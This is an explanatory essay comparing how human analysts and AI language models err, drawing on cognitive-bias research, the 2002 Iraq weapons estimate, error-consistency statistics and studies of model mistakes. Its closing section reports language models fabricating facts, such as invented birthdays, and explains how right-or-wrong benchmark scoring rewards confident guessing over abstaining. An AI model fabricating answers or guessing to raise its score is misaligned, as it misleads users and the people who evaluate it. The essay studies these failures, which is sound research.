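# Do AI systems fail the way human analysts do, and is human reliability a good enough standard?

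## How human analysts go wrong

Analysis means drawing conclusions from incomplete evidence for someone who must make a decision. An intelligence officer does this when she tells a minister whether a neighbouring country is preparing for war. So does a doctor who has to name an illness before the tests come back, or a civil servant who estimates what a new tax will do. The evidence usually fits more than one answer, and the decision often cannot wait for more. Psychologists have studied the errors people make in such judgements for more than fifty years. More recently, people have begun to give some of this work to AI language models, which also make errors. Comparing their errors with those of human analysts requires a few terms.

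Bias is error that leans the same way on average. A friend who always says he is ten minutes away when he is twenty minutes away is biased, and once you know him you can correct for it. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case, as when two garages see the same car on the same day and one quotes £200 for the repair and the other £600. Even if the average quote across all the garages in town were exactly right, most customers would still get a bad one. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove right. If it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when a weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, she is well calibrated, and if it rains on only half of them, she is overconfident. Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and claims 50 per cent confidence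 each time, is perfectly calibrated even though the answers are useless.

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs. Training on prediction alone produces a system that continues documents plausibly. Developers then train it on example answers, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a computer can mark. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it answers. Its developers typically reward working that ends in a correct result. Because each token of working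 affects later predictions, the model can do a calculation in stages, or try an approach and drop it. Unless developers connect the model to a search tool or a database, it has no separate step for looking up a fact, as opposed to writing a sentence that sounds like one.

### Three rules of thumb

The standard account of human error in judgement comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people estimate probabilities with a few heuristics, or mental short cuts, which usually work well but sometimes produce large errors in a predictable direction.

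One shortcut is representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles the typical case. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each sketch described an engineer. Some subjects heard that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the others heard the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds before reading it multiplied by a factor for how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. That factor is the same for all subjects, so the odds implied by the two sets of answers should differ by (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. The two sets of answers were practically the same. Even when a sketch described only a well-liked and able man, with nothing that bore on his profession, both sets of subjects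 put the chance that he was an engineer at one half. With no sketch at all, people used the 70 and the 30 correctly.

Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman describe subjects who heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged which sex had more names on it. Each time, the subjects wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Seeing an overturned car similarly raises a driver's estimate of the risk of accidents.

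Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates that are too close to a starting number. In one experiment, researchers spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel land on 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

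In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman review studies in which people gave ranges that they thought had a 98 per cent chance of containing some quantity. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2 per cent of the time, but in most of the studies it did so about 30 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people feel surer when their pieces of evidence agree, even when the pieces only repeat the same information and so don't make the judgment more accurate.

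Much of this evidence comes from students answering short puzzles, which differs from a professional working on a file for months. But sophisticated subjects also gave overconfident ranges, and experienced research psychologists trusted small samples far too much, so training doesn't obviously eliminate these errors.

### What happens to a hypothesis over time

Between 1978 and 1986, Richards Heuer wrote a series of articles for the CIA's analysts that applied this research to their work. He collected them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). Heuer drew on existing psychology rather than running experiments on intelligence analysts, and worked out what its findings would mean for people whose evidence arrives in fragments over years, some of it planted by an adversary. Working over such a long period gives an early guess time to become fixed, which the puzzles do not.

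Heuer's central claim is that mind-sets form quickly and change slowly. Overturning an interpretation takes much more information than forming one. He relies partly on a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter, who projected out-of-focus photographs of ordinary things, such as a fire hydrant or a dog on grass, and slowly sharpened them. People who started with a badly blurred picture needed a clearer image to recognise it than people who started with a mildly blurred one, and the longer they saw the blur, the clearer the image had to be. Heuer argues that viewers form a guess early, grow attached to it, and fit each small improvement in the picture to the guess until the contradiction is too obvious to ignore.

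Heuer suggests that an analyst who follows a foreign crisis from its first days is like someone who started with the blurriest picture, "if the results of this experiment can be generalized". He also describes pressures that no laboratory reproduced. Customers want an explanation within two or three days of an event. Once the analyst has put one in writing, both the analyst and the organisation have a stake in it. New reports then arrive one at a time, and no single report is strong enough to make them reconsider. Heuer thinks this is also why a newcomer sometimes notices what a specialist with ten years' experience has missed.

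The book also describes errors in choosing which hypotheses to consider. In the chapter *Strategies for Analytical Judgment*, Heuer describes satisficing, the practice of taking the first hypothesis that seems good enough instead of comparing all the plausible ones. Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a foreign leader will reason as the analyst would in the same position. Analysts can easily fill gaps in the evidence this way, because they can always draw on their own idea of sensible behaviour.

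Analysts can also be misled by evidence that fits every explanation. In the closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer warns them against taking comfort in a large amount of evidence for the view they favour, since the same evidence may be consistent with other views. A fever, for example, is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness he has, because most of the candidates cause fever. For choosing between them, the multiplying factor from the engineers and lawyers example is close to one, and ten more symptoms like it would barely help the doctor. Heuer proposed a procedure called the analysis of competing hypotheses to make analysts check for this, and later researchers tested it.

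In *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a National Academies committee placed Heuer's book in this tradition and remarked that lists of fallacies are not very useful, partly because researchers will keep finding more. That seems right. A list leaves out how one error leads to another, which is easier to see by following a real case from beginning to end.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on the use of force against Iraq, a senator asked the US intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of judgement they write. Estimates normally take months, but the agencies approved this one, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), on 1 October, about three weeks after the request. In its key judgements, since declassified, they stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological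 weapons" and reported that most of them believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no attempt to rebuild a nuclear weapons capability after 1991, no stocks of biological agent and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. The estimate was right about little except Iraq's missiles. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained the errors in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), and a presidential commission did so in 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, gives the fuller account of the reasoning behind the estimate.

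In 1990, US intelligence agencies badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. They had also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to more than 30,000. Because of these mistakes, analysts in the late 1990s started from the view that Iraq was probably hiding weapons again. The WMD Commission considered this a reasonable hypothesis, but said that it hardened into a presumption and that analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Some analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have persuaded them that the nuclear programme was dormant.

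Analysts then treated evidence as support for Iraqi weapons programmes even when it was also consistent with innocent explanations. Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, chiefly because the tubes could be used that way. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in artillery rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Analysts also believed that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, though UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, had found none. The CIA told one senior policymaker that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden", but the searches would also have been fruitless if the laboratories did not exist.

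Mirror-imaging may also have contributed, though that is an interpretation and not the commission's finding. Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks but kept obstructing the inspectors, because he wanted relief from sanctions and also wanted to look strong. Few outsiders would have thought this sensible, and the weapons analysts never seriously considered the possibility. The commission doubted that considering it would have changed the analysts' conclusion.

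US intelligence agencies had long held that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in 2002 they wrote with high confidence that it had them, largely on the word of one man. An Iraqi asylum seeker codenamed Curveball, who arrived in Munich in November 1999, had told German intelligence about vehicle-mounted factories for germ weapons. The Germans passed his story to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let Americans question him. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that the CIA worked from translations of German texts and that only one American official had ever met him, noting that he seemed to have a terrible hangover.

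The defence officials who circulated Curveball's story thought it was for analysts to judge whether it was true. Analysts believed it partly because it was detailed and matched what they already thought. In 2001, overhead images showed a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly used. Analysts dismissed this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool them. In 2002, a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it thought much of his reporting was true.

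Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent out almost 100 reports from Curveball. Three other sources seemed to back him up, with one report each, but the agency had already issued a notice that one of them was a fabricator. Readers of the estimate learned only that the judgement rested on multiple sources. The case is a clear example of what Tversky and Kahneman had found about repetition and confidence. The CIA did not formally declare the reporting a fabrication until May 2004.

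**Inference on inference.** The WMD Commission uses the word "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. The estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the previous year. Analysts based the total mostly on gaps in Iraq's old accounts and on what its factories could have produced. They inferred the recent growth from satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots, wrongly assuming that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. Some of the apparent increase in activity may have appeared only because the United States had more than doubled its imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites, which the analysts counting trucks did not know. Analysts also layered judgements across subjects. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that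 Iraq had little of a chemical programme, until Curveball's claims about germ factories reversed that shift. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding a biological programme, it was probably hiding a chemical one too.

Uncertainty compounds quickly in such chains. Suppose a conclusion needs three steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The conclusion then has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). People are bad at judging this intuitively. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman report, most subjects chose to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red (a 48 per cent chance) rather than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red.

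The estimate contained caveats, but they were easy to miss or misread. On page 13 the analysts admitted that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 war, but they had already said twice that Iraq was rebuilding it. They also called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his story was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

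The National Intelligence Estimate counted both the CIA and the Department of Energy among the "most agencies" that thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the two disagreed about the evidence. The CIA based its view on the tubes and would not have reached it without them. The Department of Energy, which had the centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else but that the remaining evidence was enough. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented outright, and judged in the estimate itself that the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. Some analysts therefore reached a better answer from the evidence available in 2002.

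More was lost with each step towards the public. The CIA issued an unclassified White Paper that same October. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, compared it with the original, found "striking differences" and accused the intelligence agencies of misrepresenting their own work. An appendix from the Parliament of Australia reprints the declassified text and underlines the words missing from the public version. The President's daily briefing relied heavily on headlines and left little room for doubt, and several items from one source could read like confirmation. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council, after days of trying to remove weak material from the speech. Nobody had told him that some people in the CIA doubted Curveball. A CIA division chief maintains that he warned the agency's director by telephone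 the night before. The director denies this, but Prados finds the denial hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the judgements. The commission relied a good deal on the analysts' own accounts for that conclusion. It also found that the approach of war had moved the analysts towards worst-case assumptions, which they did not disclose to readers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence put more weight on "group think", a shared presumption so strong that nobody used the agencies' own procedures for challenging it. A senior official said that outside experts would only have been "an amen chorus" when asked why none had reviewed the draft.

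The Iraq case shows how analysis can go wrong. Each error made the next one easier, and the final reader could see almost none of this process. But the case was chosen because it was a notorious failure, so it can't show how often analysts are wrong. Measuring that requires scored records of expert forecasts.

A language model asked to assess a country's weapons programme would work from the same material as a human analyst: a plausible starting assumption, many reports that trace back to one source, and summaries of summaries. The first question is whether it fails in the same ways. The second is what either answer means for the people who check its work and for the claim that AI is fit for high-stakes analysis once it is as reliable as the analysts it replaces.

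## What it means for two reasoners to fail alike

Suppose two doctors each examine the same 100 patients and diagnose 80 of them correctly. Their error rates are identical, but they may still fail in different ways. They might misdiagnose the same 20 patients, in which case neither could correct the other's mistakes, or they might have no failures in common. When both misdiagnose a patient, they might name the same wrong illness or two different ones. Their errors might lean in the same direction, for example if both tend to mistake serious illnesses for mild ones, even if they do so with different patients. One might make mistakes because she is short of sleep and the other because his textbook is out of date, so they would need different remedies.

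Someone who says that AI fails "like a human" may mean any of six things: the same error rate, the same hard questions, the same wrong answers, the same direction of bias, the same cause or the same cure. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. An editor choosing a second reader for a report needs to know whether the two readers find the same questions hard, which she can't learn from their average scores. Anyone who wants to reuse a safeguard designed for people needs to know whether AI errors have the same causes as human ones. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make mistakes after too long at one task. Rotation wouldn't reduce a language model's errors, because the model doesn't tire.

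### Measuring shared errors

Two reasoners who are usually right will often be right together just by chance, so the raw overlap between them means little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency that takes chance out. It is an application of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists already used to compare raters. Mark every answer simply as right or wrong. If the reasoners have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which they are both right or both wrong should be

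expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa compares the observed share with that figure:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

It equals 1 when the two reasoners are always right and wrong together and 0 when they overlap only as much as chance predicts. It falls below 0 when each tends to succeed where the other fails.

For the two doctors, the expected share is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 76 of the 100 patients, kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Here are the patients behind those numbers:

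| | Expected if errors are unrelated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors right | 64 | 68 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 12 |
| Only the second right | 16 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |

These doctors are wrong together twice as often as chance predicts, even though their kappa is only 0.25. When errors are rarer, kappa can be even lower for the same doubling. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) describe an invented hospital audit of 1,000 cases, in which only the clinician errs on 8 per cent, only the model on 6 per cent and both on 1.5 per cent. If the errors were unrelated, both would err on only 0.71 per cent of cases, so joint errors are 2.1 times as common as chance predicts. Kappa for the same audit works out at about 0.10. Anyone relying on a second reader therefore needs to know the number of joint errors as well as kappa.

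Geirhos and his co-authors used the measure to compare people with neural networks that recognise images. One test used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.33 between people. It was 0.07 between people and a standard network, and 0.71 between that network and a differently built one. Those networks are now outdated and weren't language models, but the human figure is still a useful reference. People score well below 1 even with each other, partly because each person makes random mistakes that others don't, so a model's kappa with people should be compared with the kappa between people.

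Kappa ignores which wrong answer each reasoner gave, so researchers need a separate count for that, such as the one in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that kappa is also too unstable to distinguish one model from another, although the gap between people and machines in such studies is probably real. Finally, reasoners that share a strategy must share errors, but a high kappa doesn't prove that they share a strategy. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can work in quite different ways and still produce the same list every time.

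### The case for difference

Schneier and Sanders think a language model's errors are distinguished more by their weirdness than by their number or severity. People's mistakes cluster at the edges of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025 that a model's mistakes are scattered across topics, so an error in calculus may be as likely as a claim that cabbages eat goats. The model sounds equally sure either way. It is also inconsistent. A model that seems to understand what makes a product profitable might still get wrong what money is.

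They concede that some of these failures are more human than they look. Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer, just as rewording a poll question changes people's answers. When a model answers a question about an obscure place by guessing a familiar place name, that looks like the availability heuristic.

The claim about scatter has not held up well. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, took school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They asked each model the same question many times and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong, which filters out random slips. The remaining failures were tightly clustered. In a problem about a juggler, 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, came in versions where two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In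 another problem, 81 per cent of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. These are small models and selected examples, but the errors are not random, and no teacher would have guessed where they fall, since a pupil who can multiply by three sevenths can also multiply by two sevenths.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in 18 current models. The test has 544 easy questions, many of them about pictures, in families of four near-identical versions. The five best models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Kelly's team also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each version, sixteen answers in all. Those five averaged 85.8 per cent. If their errors had fallen at random over every try, the average would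 have been about 60 per cent, so the failures must concentrate on particular questions. But when one of the better models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time, so the failures do not concentrate on particular skills. Models often failed on the same version as each other, and in one family 15 of the 18 did.

Schneier and Sanders were wrong about randomness but right that a person can't easily foresee where the errors will be, which matters more to a checker. They were also partly right about inconsistency. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and the rest came from questions that it failed on every try.

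How often a model expresses doubt in its wrong answers depends on who built it. Kelly and colleagues had another model label the wrong answers, and it found hedging or alternative answers in 39 per cent of the failures of Anthropic's models, 14 per cent of Google's and 7 per cent of OpenAI's. They didn't label the right answers, so their results don't show whether the hedging was a useful warning. The test also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because its makers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

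A more sweeping argument for difference comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide human judgement into seven stages and find a "fault line" at each:

- **Grounding.** People start from perception and social life, and models start from text.
- **Parsing.** People see objects and intentions in a scene, while models cut strings into tokens.
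- **Experience.** People draw on remembered events and an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds. Models draw on statistical associations between words.
- **Motivation.** People have goals and feelings, and models have none of their own.
- **Causality.** People reason about what causes what, and models rely on correlations.
- **Metacognition.** People notice that they are unsure and can withhold judgement. Models must always produce something.
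- **Value.** People put their identity and reputation behind a judgement, and a model has nothing at stake.

This argument is about causes and rests mostly on how the systems are built. No test of a model's answers could overturn it, since Quattrociocchi and his co-authors hold that the divide remains even when the answers are accurate. But the argument also can't settle whether the errors differ, because a brain and a language model could make the same mistake through different processes, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list using different methods.

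Some of the fault lines do lead to predictions, however, and the one about metacognition is too strong. The paper asserts that models "lack metacognition entirely". *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the research, concludes that models can perform some functions of metacognition, such as giving confidence scores that roughly match their accuracy, though with substantial gaps. It also reports the view that models do this only by imitating patterns in human writing. For someone checking a model's work, that dispute matters less than whether the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong.

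### The same mistakes on different puzzles

Most comparisons count errors. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the rule behind each wrong answer. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a public set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red.

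The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people attempting 800 puzzles. LeGris and colleagues collected the machine answers by running two reasoning models that anyone can download ten times on each of 400 puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B solved 72 per cent at high reasoning effort, 51 per cent at medium and 25 per cent at low. People solve about 60 per cent on a first attempt.

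To reconstruct an error, the researchers started from a short computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. They asked an AI model to change a few lines so that the program would give the same wrong answer as a person or model had. They kept the altered program only if its output matched that answer, allowing a mismatch of one or two cells in larger grids. Each program they kept is a candidate for the rule the solver followed. After setting aside likely misclicks and answers that just copied a grid, the researchers reproduced 49 per cent of people's errors and between 51 and 63 per cent of the models'.

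People and models went wrong in three of the same ways, one of which was oversimplifying. On the 400 puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs behind people's errors were 19 per cent shorter than the correct ones. Some of that difference comes from the editing procedure, which tends to shorten programs anyway. When the researchers ran it on correct answers, the programs became 5 per cent shorter, which leaves about 14 percentage points attributable to the errors. The corresponding figure was 12 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 29 for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

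People and models also both use rules that fit only some of the evidence. Such rules account for 21 per cent of the human errors that the researchers could reproduce, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort and 40 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. Both also pick the wrong feature, which was the most common type of error for people (45 per cent) and for every version of the models (43 to 64 per cent). The odd-one-out puzzle combines these errors. Its most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a simpler rule that works for the first two examples but fails on the third.

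LeGris and colleagues call this satisficing, Heuer's word for the same habit in analysts. They have some evidence about its cause in machines. When they lowered GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort and changed nothing else, the extra shortening grew from 19 points at high effort to 23 at medium and 29 at low, as expected if simple wrong rules come from stopping the search too soon. Nobody varied the people's effort in this way, so it remains a reasonable guess that their simple wrong rules have the same cause.

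But people and models mostly made these mistakes on different puzzles. The researchers ranked the 400 puzzles by how often each group solved them and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relation. The correlation between people and the models was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the four model set-ups. Three of those set-ups are the same model at different levels of effort, so some of that agreement is unsurprising. The weak correlation between people and models is the more important result.

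The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the changes in the reconstructed programs. Given a human error and a machine error on the same puzzle, a classifier would correctly identify which was which 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 68 to 77 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, which is less accurate than people, but 57 to 63 per cent for the two set-ups that beat people, which is not reliably better than guessing. The stronger set-ups therefore make mistakes that look more human, at least to classifiers that only count which operations a program gained or lost. However, they were no more like people than the weaker set-ups were in which puzzles they found hard.

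The reconstructions have several limits as evidence. The method could not reconstruct about half of the errors. Its edits could never make a program longer, so the sample probably misses errors where the solver made the rule too complicated. An AI model sorted the errors into types, and when the researchers planted errors of a known type, the procedure recovered the right type at best 76 per cent of the time. Labels for the causes of errors are generally unreliable. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages and several AI models judged 179 worked answers to mathematical questions. They agreed on whether an answer was wrong, but not on whether the model that wrote it had noticed a key detail and then dropped it. The difficulty correlations don't depend on reconstructions or labels, since they need only a record of who got what right.

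Other studies disagree about how far people and models find the same questions hard. On Kelly and colleagues' easy questions, people without calculators did worst at logic and symbol-handling and best at looking at pictures, while models did the opposite. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. However, *HUME* (2025), which covers tasks such as judging how similar two texts are, reports a positive correlation of 0.52 on average, and 0.47 for GPT-5. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, also found that models generally do better on the puzzles that more people solve. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles on which every human judgement was wrong.

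The choice of questions explains part of this. Kelly's team looked for questions that people find easy and models get wrong, which lowers the correlation. A mixture of clear tasks and very vague ones would raise it, because vague tasks are hard for people and models alike. How much difficulty the two share therefore depends on the kind of work, and a figure from one kind can't be applied to another.

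### Questions that the models have already read

Tests that revealed biases in people are less informative when given to language models, because the models may have seen the answers in training. The engineers-and-lawyers problem, for example, has appeared since the 1970s in textbooks, lecture notes and, later, blog posts, usually with the right answer and an explanation of the trap. Language models train on this kind of text, a problem researchers call contamination. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) repeated classic tests on the newest commercial models and no longer found the errors that earlier studies had reported. It suggests that the models may recognise the questions. A pass on the original wording is therefore weak evidence that a model would take account of a base rate buried in a real file.

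Small changes to a question can reveal that a model was relying on recognition. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, lowered the accuracy of six models, including DeepSeek-R1, by 7 percentage points on average and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Recognition can also cause errors. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that the researchers had changed. An experienced analyst can make the same mistake when a new crisis resembles an old one. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem with questionnaires, where models can recall the items of common psychological inventories and adjust their answers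 to reach a target score.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) fairly objects that prior exposure also affects how people do on these tests. A student who has read Tversky and Kahneman will do better on the engineer-lawyer problem, and nobody concludes from this that she can't reason. Developers also rarely publish their training data, so contamination is hard to prove in a given case. Both points are reasons to test people as well as models on new questions with the same structure, and neither makes the old questions any more informative.

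Contamination may also affect the puzzle results, since the coloured grids are public. If a model had seen the solutions to some of them in training, those puzzles would be easy for it however hard people find them. That would weaken the correlation between what models and people find difficult, so the true correlation could be somewhat higher than 0.30 to 0.34.

### From puzzles to analysis

A grid puzzle has one intended answer, and all the evidence is accurate and on the screen. The analysts who wrote about Iraq in 2002 had missing evidence, an informant who made things up, and a customer who was waiting. Some of the puzzle errors resemble theirs. Misjudging the aluminium tubes, for example, is much like picking the wrong feature in a grid. But several of the reasons that error went uncorrected, such as a written judgement to defend and a year of reports each too weak to overturn it, have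 no counterpart in a puzzle that takes a few minutes. We therefore can't tell from the grids whether a model that satisfices on them would do better or worse on a file like the one on Iraq.

There is little evidence from tasks closer to analysis. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) includes a comparison on 89 pitches for management research, a task that at least requires judgement. A pair of models trained for the task, based on GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B, judged 56 pitches correctly, and the majority view of 48 experts was correct on 37. Both the pair and the majority were wrong on 20, where unrelated errors would have given about 19, and kappa is 0.03. The models were about as likely to be wrong when the experts were wrong as when the experts were right. With so few pitches, the true kappa could easily be higher, and the special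 training may have moved the models away from expert opinion.

In medicine, some errors made by clinicians and models go by the same names, such as anchoring and overconfidence. Amoei and colleagues warn that a shared name doesn't prove that clinicians and models get the same cases wrong. They recommend that each hospital, before adopting a model, count how often both are wrong about the same patient. As of October 2026, they knew of no published count that used unaided clinicians and a fixed version of the model.

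## Errors of fact

An analyst's report can go wrong before any reasoning starts, because a name, date or quotation in it is false. In the Iraq case, Curveball supplied many of the false facts. A language model can produce false claims even when no source has lied. Fabrication, often called hallucination, is a specific false statement, such as an invented source, presented as fact. The alternative is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying one does not know.

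In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. An explanation of this error has to cover both why the model didn't have the date and why it answered anyway.

### Gaps in what a model has learned

Models learn spelling well because it follows patterns that recur across millions of documents. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, a model can't work it out from other people's.

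Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by comparing writing with marking. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half picked at random from all the plausible errors. A model can mark the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The proof shows that when the same model writes statements of its own, its error rate is at least

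2 × (its error rate as a marker) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers (the right date and "I don't know"), so the second term is tiny. δ is usually small too, because training on prediction penalises miscalibration. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training data, the model can't distinguish the true date from the other 364. It therefore marks answers badly, and by the inequality it must also write falsehoods, even if every document it learned from was accurate.

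To estimate how many facts fall into such gaps, the paper uses a method from Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. Turing's method puts the chance that her next bird will be a new species at about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only on prediction should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The model should get Einstein's birthday right because it appears in so many places, but it may get a deputy minister's wrong, and analysts often have to write about officials at that level.

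Some errors of fact have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds, when it has one. This may be partly because the model receives the word in chunks (D/EEP/SEE/K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Writing out the steps helps with counting, but it can't supply a date that the model never learned. Models can also repeat falsehoods that are common in their training text.

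The proof applies to models trained only on prediction. A system that answered from a fixed database, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate. So later training could in principle remove the problem.

### What a guess is worth

Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists because of how developers mark their tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know", even when the guess is unlikely to be right. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right, for example, earns 0.1 points on average.

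Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50 per cent, and the 10 per cent guess loses 0.8 points on average. With a penalty of nine points, it pays only above 90 per cent.

Nine of the ten popular tests that the paper examines mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth allows partial credit, but may still rank "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains fabrications. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the versions that guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article on the same research, illustrates this with two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.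 The last two columns apply the two marking rules to its figures:

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Score, no penalty | Score, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |

The model that almost never abstains wins slightly on the usual measure, although it makes nearly three times as many false statements.

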